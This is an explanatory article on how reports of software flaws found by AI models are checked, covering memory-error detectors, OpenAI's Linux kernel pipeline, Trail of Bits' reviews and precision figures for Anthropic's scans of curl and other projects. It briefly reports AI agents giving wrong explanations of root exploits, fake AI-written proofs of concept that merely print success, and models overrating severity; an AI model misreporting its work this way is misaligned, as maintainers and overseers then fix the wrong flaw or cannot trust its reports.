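A flaw should be rated lower if the conditions for exploiting it are hard to meet. Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, complains that flaws that are impractical to exploit on a large scale now get the kind of publicity that log4shell got, though attackers could use log4shell almost anywhere with very little preparation. He counts October's PHP flaws among the impractical ones. He still wants people to patch them, but fears that repeated false alarms will make defenders slow to respond to a real emergency.

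Duplicates are easier to catch. A program can compare the affected lines of code with those in existing reports, ideally before anyone spends a day on an exploit. But one mistake can produce two reports that look different, such as a crash in one part of the server and a corrupted record in another. If a single fix stops both, they probably have the same cause. According to Poireault, more than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger (1,654 of 7,349) were duplicates.

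### Test oracles

A test oracle is a mechanical check of whether a test triggered a flaw. Its result doesn't depend on how convincing the model's argument is.

Older tools had trouble proving that a suspected flaw was real. InfoQ (2026) reports how the security researcher Thomas Ptacek compares them with model agents. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, produce many hypothetical bugs that people have to sort at great expense. Fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input, produce crashes without explaining them, and some of those crashes go unresolved for months. A model agent can form a hypothesis, test it and describe the path that the attacker's data takes. It also gives a confidence level, but that is only the model's own estimate, so the test result is much better evidence.

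For memory mistakes like the username bug, the usual oracle is a memory-error detector, because waiting for a crash isn't reliable. If a visitor sends a 17-letter username to a server with room for 16 letters, the extra letter may overwrite a byte that nothing uses, and the server keeps running normally.

AddressSanitizer, a widely used detector, catches that one letter. The programmer compiles the server with the detector on, and the compiler inserts a check before the program's reads and writes to memory. It also leaves a forbidden zone around each block of memory, and the detector keeps a map of which bytes the program may touch. When the server tries to write the 17th letter into the forbidden zone, the detector stops the program and prints the line responsible and the block that overflowed. The detector also keeps freed memory off limits for a while, which catches mistakes like the one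 in Heelan's example. The Linux kernel has its own detector, which works similarly.

Detectors miss some errors. AddressSanitizer normally treats a whole record as one block, so it misses an overflow from one field into the next. If the field after the username stores whether the user is an administrator, a long name could turn a visitor into an administrator without setting off an alarm. The detector also checks only the code that the test runs. And a genuine alarm doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the error, because the test may have called a routine with data that the full program would never pass to it.

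Another check is to run the proof of concept on a clean build, meaning a fresh copy compiled from the project's official source code at the version named in the report. The model may have added debugging code or turned off protections in its own copy, and its test may work only because of those changes. The tester should also send a normal ten-letter name as a control. If that crashes the server too, the setup is probably broken.

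According to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), its reports to other companies and maintainers typically describe a flaw's impact and the affected versions, and give the steps to reproduce it or a proof of concept where possible. Where feasible, they also include a ready-made test environment, so the recipient doesn't have to guess which settings OpenAI used.

The recipient still has to run the test, not just read it. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that a team at VulnCheck now regularly sees fake AI-written proofs of concept for high-profile flaws. The team most often rejects code repositories because they contain no exploit code. A script can print "access obtained" without attacking anything. It can also attack whoever runs it, so the recipient should use an isolated machine.

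To show that an attacker can do more than cause a crash, the tester has to define success before running the exploit. For a Linux flaw of the kind OpenAI was looking for, the test starts in an ordinary user's account, and the goal is to reach root, the administrator account with full control. The tester could put a random code in a file that only root can read. Returning the code would show that the exploit got past the ordinary user's permissions, because a model can't produce the code merely by reporting success.

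The definition must also specify which protections are running on the target machine, since an exploit that works only with them switched off is little evidence that a normal computer is vulnerable. Some exploits depend on timing and may work once in 20 tries. The vulnerability is still real, but the tester should record the success rate, because the crashes from 19 failed tries might alert the target's owner.

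Differential testing can provide evidence of a flaw without a crash or a break-in. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should behave alike and looks for differences. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes how the company's engineers did this with cryptographic libraries, which many other programs rely on for encryption and identity checks. Several of these libraries read X.509 certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. If one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one is probably wrong. The comparison turned up several problems with certificates and one with an encryption method in PyCA, a set of Python cryptography projects.

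When two libraries give different results for the same certificate, the difference doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes the standard allows both results. Somebody has to read the standard, then work out whether an attacker benefits. Accepting a forged certificate is a security hole, but rejecting a valid one is usually just a nuisance. Comparing the libraries also won't reveal a mistake that both of them make.

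The method used to be expensive because engineers had to write custom code to connect each program to the same test. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote that code, and that the team had results within days instead of weeks or months.

### When nothing crashes

Suppose the username server also lets customers download their invoices. Ana's invoice has an address ending in 1041, and when she changes the number to 1042, she receives Ben's. The server ran its code as written, without a memory error, so a memory-error detector reports nothing. A model may flag that the code never checks who owns an invoice, but a reviewer has to establish several facts before calling this a vulnerability.

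The reviewer most needs to know what rule the server was supposed to follow. Invoices are normally private, but a public body might publish its own on purpose. She can look for the rule in the documentation or see whether similar pages check ownership. If neither settles it, she has to ask the maintainer.

She also needs to test a complete installation, because the check may be outside the server's code. Many companies put a separate program in front of their servers to decide which requests get through, and a database can have its own access rules. A model that has read only the server's code could easily miss both.

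Then the reviewer creates two ordinary accounts, for Ana and Ben, and puts a recognisable phrase in Ben's invoice. She requests the invoice as Ben, to confirm that the request works, and then as Ana. If Ana receives the phrase, the reviewer must check that Ana's account doesn't have administrator rights by accident. Finally, she should find out how much an attacker could take. If the invoice numbers run in order, one customer could download everyone's invoices, but if each invoice's address contains a long random code, Ana would need to obtain Ben's first.

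Trail of Bits found real flaws of this type. It reported a gap in the permission checks of an older programming interface at python.org, the Python language's website. In aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, it found that a cookie could regain a broader scope after a program saved and reloaded it. Cookies often prove that a user has logged in, so sending one to the wrong site can give that site access to the user's account. The library could also send login credentials to the wrong site when that site requested them.

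Trail of Bits reported eight problems in aiohttp, and the maintainers fixed all of them within hours. Their quick agreement is good evidence that the behaviour was wrong, since they know what the library is meant to do.

Once someone has settled on a rule, such as "one customer can't fetch another's invoice", a programmer can turn it into an automatic test. Whenever the code changes, the test checks that the code still follows the rule, but it doesn't cover rules that nobody wrote down. Engineers in Patch the Planet used Codex to write such tests from projects' specifications.

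### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

OpenAI put most of these steps into one automated system, which it described on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The system searched the latest version of the kernel using a cyber model that OpenAI hadn't yet released.

One group of agents first picked out the security-relevant code that a user with few privileges can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines. A second group then searched that code for flaws and returned the 2,308 candidates.

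Triage agents then tried to trigger each candidate inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one, and reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) adds that the agents kept evidence from each run, so a reviewer could check what had happened without relying on an agent's summary. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* gives the total as 1,726, but OpenAI's text, as quoted by The Indian Express, gives 1,724.

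The other 584 candidates may still be real, because an agent can fail to reproduce a real flaw if it can't create the right conditions. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI blamed incorrect analysis by the model for only 3%. It's unclear whether that means 3% of all the candidates (about 69) or of those the agents couldn't reproduce (about 18), but either way, most of the 584 apparently failed for other reasons.

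Exploit-writing agents tested the most promising flaws on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gained root access and 291 proofs of concept that leaked information. Some of the root exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them by the patch that would fix them and counted 948 distinct cases.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all candidates | Cost of whole run per item |
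|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | | 100% | $526 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | 74.7% | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | 50.6% | $1,038 |
| Distinct cases | 948 | 81.1% | 41.1% | $1,280 |

The 59% of candidates that could look like false alarms in the last row include real flaws that leaked information without giving root access, as well as duplicates. OpenAI merged duplicates only after the exploit stage, so the 1,724 reproduced findings presumably include duplicates too.

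An early run showed why a working exploit needs a further check. The agents claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. In those cases, the test correctly detected root access, but the agent's explanation was wrong. A maintainer who trusted that explanation would have repaired one flaw and left the one the exploit used.

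OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw. One way to check this is to fix only that flaw and run the exploit again. If the exploit still gains root access, either the fix is incomplete or the exploit uses something else.

Merging duplicates within the run also couldn't show whether other people had found the same flaws. OpenAI's scan and manual analysis took 10 days. By the end, the kernel's developers had already patched 61 of the 948, were preparing fixes for another 43, and were receiving or discussing public reports of 299 more. If those groups don't overlap, about 43% of the cases were already known to someone else. The run therefore added less to what defenders knew, but the fixes and public reports are some outside evidence that those flaws were real.

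The whole run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, the price customers pay to send requests to the model. That is about $1,280 per distinct case, including the cost of writing proposed patches. OpenAI calls the figure an upper limit because it expects better tools to lower the cost. The average also divides the full cost among the root exploits alone, although the run produced the 291 information leaks too.

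But API credits don't cover labor. Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI contacts the maintainers, and other engineers had to build the system. If a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spent an eight-hour day on each case, that would add $800 per case, and reviewing all the cases would take one person about four years. The total also excludes the maintainers' time and the work of installing the fixes. A company repeating the run would need to budget much more than $1.2 million.

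The number of exploits also depends heavily on the target. OpenAI ran the system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that exposes less code and that Google pays researchers to attack. The agents wrote 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. A flaw that gives root access on an ordinary desktop may therefore do nothing on a server whose owner has switched off the affected part of the kernel.

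### The review in Patch the Planet

OpenAI could use its own staff to check its Linux findings, but volunteer maintainers usually have no staff to do this. In Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits check findings for them. OpenAI says the review is needed because its models, though good at finding vulnerabilities, also produce "a high volume of false positives", a problem it has little commercial reason to exaggerate.

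The engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. When a model reports a possible flaw, an engineer reproduces the evidence and compares the claim with the project's documentation and threat model (a description of which attackers the software should withstand and what it should protect). The engineer also removes duplicates, reassesses the severity and decides which confirmed flaws need attention first. The maintainer receives a report, often with a patch, only after these steps, and decides whether to use the patch and how to disclose the flaw.

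Whether a bug counts as a security flaw can depend on the threat model, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a program crashes when its settings file contains a very long line. If only the computer's administrator can edit that file, an attacker would already need full control to cause the crash, so most projects would call it an ordinary bug. If customers can upload settings files to a shared server, one customer could use the same crash to cut off the others.

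Models often lack the information to determine which case applies. Trail of Bits found that they rate everything as critical without explicit guidance. Its general tool for filtering out false reports helped only somewhat, while PyCA's own security documentation was "dramatically effective". The company recommends that maintainers write down their threat model and severity rules, and add an AGENTS.md file listing the documents AI agents should read. A volunteer can do this once and benefit whenever someone uses a model to review the project, provided the person or the model reads the file.

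In its first week on the initiative, Trail of Bits covered 19 projects and filed 51 public issues, as well as private reports. It had to clear dozens of engineers' schedules to do this. The initiative already had a waiting list, so this kind of review can't reach most open-source software without many more reviewers.

### When a second model helps

Using another model as the reviewer would cost much less. Patch the Planet does this for part of the work. One of its systems takes publicly known vulnerabilities and searches other programs for similar mistakes. Judging agents check each candidate twice for false positives, and the system then checks for duplicates. An engineer confirms whatever is left. Trail of Bits says almost all the output was useful, though it gives no error rate, and the system had the advantage of starting from mistakes that had already proved dangerous elsewhere.

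A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model produces 100 false reports and a judge wrongly accepts 20 of them. If a second judge has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, only about four get past both.

Now suppose the first judge wrongly accepted 15 of those 20 because the code that makes the reported flaws harmless is in a file that neither judge received. The second judge will wrongly accept all 15 too. The judges may still make independent mistakes on the other 85 reports, but they will rarely both be wrong about the same one, so about 15 false reports get through instead of four.

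Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Three models always reported a flaw in Fort's repaired FreeBSD code, so a vote among them would have been unanimous and wrong. Models learn from much of the same public code and writing about security, so they very likely share some tendencies, such as treating any unchecked length as dangerous.

A second model may be more useful for checking a reported flaw if it has something the first one lacked, such as missing files, the project's threat model, or a clean machine on which to run the proof of concept. Even another copy of the same model can be useful if it runs the test, since a memory-error detector won't go off merely because the model predicted an error. A different model that only rereads the first one's explanation has less to go on, and a confident explanation may mislead it. It is probably better to give the second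 model the code and the claim without the explanation, and ask it to find a reason the attack would fail.

OpenAI had used some of these ideas in Aardvark, a security agent it introduced in 2025 and later renamed Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent wrote a threat model of the project, searched for flaws and tried to trigger each one in an isolated environment. Trying to trigger a flaw provides evidence from outside the AI model, but the threat model is the agent's own work. If the threat model wrongly listed the settings file as editable only by administrators, that error would probably carry through the rest of Aardvark's work, and a judge given the same threat model might accept it too.

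OpenAI now also offers this kind of checking for reports from other sources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes Daybreak Red Team, a product in early access whose agents can test findings from code scanners, bug bounty hunters and outside researchers. A company that used an OpenAI model to find the flaws should give more weight to the test results than to the agents' agreement, since the agents may reason in similar ways to the model.

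Adding judges also means rejecting more real flaws. If two judges each wrongly reject 10% of real flaws, and their errors are independent, requiring approval from both would reject 19%. A maintainer with 500 unread reports may accept that loss, but the owner of a payment system may prefer to have a person review every report on which the judges disagree.

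## How many reports survive review

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. A maintainer with 500 unread reports would like to know it in advance, because low precision means more wasted checking. Published figures for Anthropic's models range from 11% to 94%. Much of the difference comes from what reviewers counted as a real flaw and how thoroughly people had already searched the program.

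### Why rare flaws make false reports common

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, the blocks of code that each do one job, and 50 of them contain a vulnerability. A scanner that catches 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones would flag 45 flawed functions and about 1,000 sound ones. The maintainer would receive about 1,045 reports, and only about 4% of them would be real.

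Suppose a reproduction step then runs a test for each report, and 95% of the real flaws pass, along with 1% of the false reports. About 43 real flaws and 10 false reports remain, so precision rises to about 81%, but the maintainer loses about two real flaws that the test failed to trigger.

The second step helps so much because it multiplies odds that the scan has already raised. Before the scan, the odds that a given function is flawed are 1 to 1,999. The scanner is 90 times as likely to flag a flawed function as a sound one, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 22. Passing the test multiplies them by 95, to about 4.3 to 1, if errors in the two steps are independent.

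The next table keeps the scanner and the test the same and changes only the number of flawed functions.

| Flawed functions in 100,000 | Precision after the scan | Precision after reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31% | 98% |
| 50 | 4% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 30% |

Precision therefore depends on both the scanner and the program. If the maintainer fixes the 43 flaws and scans again, the same scanner's precision will be much lower, unless it leaves out reports that people have already rejected.

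Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a similar improvement in practice. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on high-risk parts of Firefox, but those models only read the code and produced too many false reports for Mozilla to use them widely. Results improved when Mozilla put newer models in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and let them write and run a test for each suspected bug. Mozilla credits both the newer models and the harness, so this doesn't show how much the tests alone contributed.

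### Anthropic's open-source scans

Anthropic published its first large set of results on 22 May 2026. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

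In the invented program with 50 flawed functions, a scanner with 90% precision could wrongly flag at most five of the 99,950 sound ones. So either flaws were more common in these projects, or Mythos Preview made far fewer false reports than the invented scanner, or both.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. That projection is reliable only if the 1,752 reviewed findings were typical, and the update doesn't explain how Anthropic chose them. If reviewers began with the clearest cases, a smaller share of the rest will turn out to be high or critical.

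Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard. By 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as a bug that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic counts this way because it learns the firms' verdicts long before the maintainers'. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the firms judged a reported bug to be real, including some bugs that the maintainers already knew about or considered unimportant.

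VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the rate because Anthropic's ledger contains so many duplicates and withdrawn findings. If all 1,654 duplicates had come from the reviewed group, distinct real flaws would make up about 68% of that group. The actual share is probably higher. Anthropic's count of reports sent without outside review fell when it removed duplicates in November, which suggests that many of the duplicates were among those reports.

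Garrity had also doubted the rate in September because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The low number of fixes is weak evidence that the reports were false, since a real flaw can go unfixed.

A bigger problem for maintainers is that the firms' rate doesn't cover most of the reports they receive. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, 3,225 (63%) went directly to maintainers without the outside check. The dashboard includes a warning that these may contain false positives, but no precision figure for them.

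### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview. Its own engineers reviewed them and rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. But Mozilla's account doesn't include the number of reports that the engineers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate precision. It would be excellent if the 271 bugs came from 280 reports, but a lot of work would have been wasted if there were 2,000.

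The curl project has published complete counts. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but never got it. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl up 2026 summary* that someone with access ran the scan for him instead. The report arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code, and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one of the five findings as a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing, since he saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools at finding flaws.

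Those earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find. Mythos Preview was searching a program close to the bottom row of the table, so one in five is a poor guide to how it would do on neglected code. Five reports are also too few to estimate any rate well.

A larger batch came on 5 November from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans important open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said exactly which model the service uses. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he writes that the automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it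 described.

Five of the 45 reports in this batch described a vulnerability, and 41 described a genuine mistake in the code. Precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, or 91% if any genuine mistake does.

| Scan | Model | Reviewer | What the reviewer received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, to 22 May | Mythos Preview | Six outside firms; Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% confirmed high or critical |
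| Open-source projects, to 2 November | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | Outside firms | 6,376 of 37,966 candidates | 94.2% real, including duplicates and flaws unlikely to get a fix |
| Firefox 150 | Mythos Preview | Mozilla | Unpublished number of reports | 271 bugs fixed; precision unknown |
| curl, May | Mythos | curl's security team | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug |
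| curl, November | OSS Scanner, exact model unknown | curl's maintainers | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

The 91% for curl is close to the rates from Anthropic's outside firms. Together, these figures are good evidence that the models can find real bugs. The models are much worse at judging whether an attacker could exploit a bug. Stenberg thinks AI models are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, though he says human reporters are too.

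The 11% is also partly due to stricter judging. Curl had recently tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities because it was receiving so many reports of problems that would almost never occur in practice. Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch.

Precision also gives every report the same weight. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic had used OSS Scanner to report a much more serious flaw in curl. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory that it had already freed, and possibly run the attacker's code. The attack needed so many conditions that a crash was the most likely outcome, but curl's maintainers still rated the flaw's severity as high and shortened the release cycle by two weeks to ship the fix. They would presumably accept many trivial reports to learn about that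 one.

### Severity ratings shrink on review

The outside firms rated many flaws lower than the model had. By May, they had judged 1,587 flaws to be real. The model had rated all of these high or critical, and the firms confirmed that rating for 69% of them.

Garrity compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings in the ledger that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement unless someone who knows how to rate severity gives it instructions.

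This gap could exist even if Claude didn't exaggerate across the board. In May it had rated only 27% of its candidates high or critical, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. Even if a model's ratings were too high as often as they were too low, the highest ratings would include many overestimates, which a second reviewer would then lower. Either way, maintainers should expect to downgrade many of the flaws that arrive marked high or critical, and they shouldn't let the label alone decide which report they read first.

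Severity ratings also mean different things in different projects. Mozilla rates a bug high if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and a tool like AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous memory error. It generally doesn't write an exploit to find out more. Curl rated its September flaw high rather than critical because an attack would be difficult. Mozilla's rule saves time and avoids dismissing a flaw that a better attacker could use. But an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so Mozilla's 180 high-severity bugs can't be counted as 180 ways to take over a browser.

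### What the October totals rest on

In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Its own open-source scans had found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were rated high or critical.

The partners found and counted 96% of these flaws themselves. Neither Help Net Security nor CNA reports what a partner had to do before calling a flaw verified. One company might have run a proof of concept on a clean build, while another might have accepted an engineer's opinion or a second model's. The partners had some reason to be careful, because false reports waste their engineers' time. But a company has little reason to argue about whether a bug in its own code counts as a vulnerability if it plans to fix the bug anyway.

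The number of vulnerabilities among the partners' 129,000 verified flaws could depend heavily on what "verified" means. In curl's November batch, only five of the 41 genuine problems were vulnerabilities. If "verified" meant only that the code was wrong, and the partners' flaws divided in the same proportion, about 16,000 of the 129,000 would be vulnerabilities. The real share is likely to be higher because the partners' software had probably had less scrutiny than curl, but outsiders can't tell how much higher without a definition.

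The total averages about 3,900 flaws for each of the 33 organisations that supplied data, though the number may vary widely between them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs by late May, including 400 rated high or critical. Its team considered the false positive rate better than human testers', but Anthropic's update didn't give the rate.

According to CNA, Anthropic called the totals a likely undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. About a sixth of the members supplied data, so the partners' total would be about six times higher if the others found just as much on average. But about 150 of the roughly 200 members joined only in June, so they had at most two months of the period to find anything. Partners with large totals may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The true number is almost certainly above 129,000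 by the partners' own definitions, but there is little evidence that it is five times as high.

The figure of 5,500 flaws from open-source scans is easier to assess. It is close to the number outside firms had confirmed by early November and far below the number of candidate flaws, so it probably leaves out unreviewed reports.

### How outsiders can check

Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, complained in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the company's data seemed "fishy" and that withholding the details was a big problem. He noted that few of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Outsiders can still check some claims about a model they can't use, though each method has limits.

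Public advisories are the simplest evidence. An advisory normally identifies the software and describes the flaw, so a reader can often find the change that fixed it, as Willison did with OpenBSD. Advisories are less useful for counting findings. When VulnCheck searched public records in April, 75 CVE entries mentioned Anthropic, but only 40 credited its researchers and one explicitly credited Glasswing. By November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting two of them.

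Such counts can be far too low, because maintainers may fix a flaw without an advisory or put many flaws under one CVE number. For Firefox 150, Mozilla put 316 internally found bugs, including those from Mythos Preview, under three CVE numbers. It also published a small sample of the original reports so that outsiders could judge their quality. In one, a test page added more than 65,535 rows to a table and overflowed a 16-bit number that Firefox used for page layout. Automated fuzzing had missed the bug for years. Because Mozilla chose the sample, it shows what the model can do but not how often.

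A maintainer's confirmation is better evidence that a flaw matters, because the maintainer knows what the software should do and has no stake in the model's reputation. Anyone can now follow curl's verdicts on minor flaws online. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports by November, but this means only that they had responded, not that they had confirmed the flaws. They had released fixes for 629, up from the 97 that eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gave for May. Fixes are stronger evidence that the flaws were worth repairing, but they arrive late.

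A cryptographic commitment lets a company keep information secret and later prove that it already had it. Anthropic's ledger uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Anyone with the text can recompute the hash, but recovering the text from the hash is impractical, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash.

Suppose Anthropic had found the missing length check in the username server. It would write down the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, and publish only the hash of that document. After the disclosure period, it would publish the document too. A reader could then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hadn't changed the document in the meantime.

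The hash wouldn't show that the flaw was real, because a false report can be hashed too. It also wouldn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date a hash appeared in the ledger. Outsiders can confirm only the date they first saw a hash.

Commitments help expose mistakes. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, and anyone who keeps a copy of the ledger can check that promise. This is how VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn findings. But the ledger doesn't cover everything. In November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

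Public counts of fixed flaws also differ. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while Garrity found 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. By November the figures were 629 and 217. The difference is unexplained, though the two sources may apply different rules to flaws whose details are still secret. Anyone who cites a number of fixes should say which source it came from.

Independent testers can run the model on material that the developer didn't choose, as AISI did for simulated attacks. Anthropic reports that XBOW, a security company, praised Mythos Preview's precision relative to the amount of text it processed. But the developer still decides who may test a restricted model. A test built from known flaws also can't measure how many false reports the model makes on a real program, where flaws are rare.

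The curl scan in May had the advantage that people with no connection to Anthropic judged every claimed vulnerability and published the result, good or bad. A more informative study would do the same with, say, 50 randomly chosen projects, and count how many reports were new vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, duplicates or mistakes.

### What review costs maintainers

Once the reproduction step has removed most false reports, making the reports more accurate would save almost no further work. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to reject a false report and two working days (16 hours) to confirm, fix and announce a real flaw. In the original example, the 1,000 false reports would take 2,000 hours and the 45 real flaws 720. After the reproduction step, the false reports would take only 20 hours, but the real flaws would still take nearly 700.

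Curl went through a similar change. It closed its bug bounty after a period of worthless AI-written submissions, and the reports became good around March 2026. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

For each report, Stenberg verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared, writes an advisory and corresponds with the researcher. The reports are very long, even when the issue is simple. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl before the surge in reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

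A large organisation can handle so many reports more easily. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Curl has a small core team and no parent organisation. Stenberg wants companies that use it to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers, though he doesn't expect much to change.

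Anthropic's outside firms take some work off maintainers by reproducing flaws and writing the reports. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this route. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, and Anthropic attributes part of the backlog to a lack of capacity. Delay also makes reports less useful. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had noticed the same problem in June with a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report.

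Sending unreviewed reports directly avoids that queue but leaves maintainers to check them. Curl had agreed to receive such reports when it joined OSS Scanner. Stenberg spread the 45 reports over several days so that they wouldn't overwhelm the team. When he described the results, 11 of the bugs still had no fix. He said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

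Since 26 October 2026, curl has also required researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, while it handles more serious ones in private. Stenberg hopes that more people will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them slightly more time to use a flaw before users have the patch. He accepts that risk for minor flaws because he sees no other way to keep up.

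Stenberg would also like to reject more reports as trivial, but curl can't ignore every low-severity vulnerability. The CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to assign a number to a genuine flaw, someone else can. He also asks researchers who use AI to write a short opening paragraph themselves, explaining the problem, before the model's full report.

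## What a report of no flaws shows

Curl's maintainers could check all 45 of the reports they received in November, but they couldn't tell from those reports which flaws the scanner had missed. A real flaw leaves evidence, such as the crash when someone sends 200 As to the username server. But if a model overlooks the missing length check, its report looks the same as a report on a sound server. The mistake then goes unnoticed until someone else, possibly an attacker, finds the flaw.

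A defender who gets a report of no flaws wants to know the model's recall, the share of real flaws that it reports. Reviewers can measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, by checking the reports. They can measure recall directly only if they already have a complete list of the flaws the model is meant to find.

### Three meanings of "clean"

If a model scans the username server and reports no flaws, that shows only that one search found none. The model may have stopped after reading a few files, or a filter may have blocked the request. With Fable 5.2, blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8, so the clean result may come from a weaker model than the one the defender chose.

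A report of no flaws is more useful if it names the parts examined. If it lists only the login code, the reader can see that nobody looked at the invoice code. But a model can open a file without noticing a flaw in it. *VulContextBench* (2026), a test built from 111 real vulnerabilities, found that coding agents usually opened the security-critical code and then failed to report it.

Even running a line of code many times may not reveal its flaw. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability in the media library FFmpeg that an AI agent found in early 2026. Automated fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without flagging it, presumably because none of their inputs contained the data that triggers the flaw.

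The strongest reports of no flaws include a proof about the code, for example that no username, however long, can make the server write outside the 16 bytes reserved for it. Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Most clean reports don't contain one, so the defender has to estimate how much the search missed.

### Testing on flaws that people have already fixed

One way to estimate recall is to take old flaws, restore the code to the version just before each fix, and see how many the model finds. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes such a test at Airbnb, which used flaws reported by bug bounty hunters, outside testers and the company's own engineers. One agent reviewed the code without knowing about the flaw, and a second judged whether its findings would have dealt with the problem.

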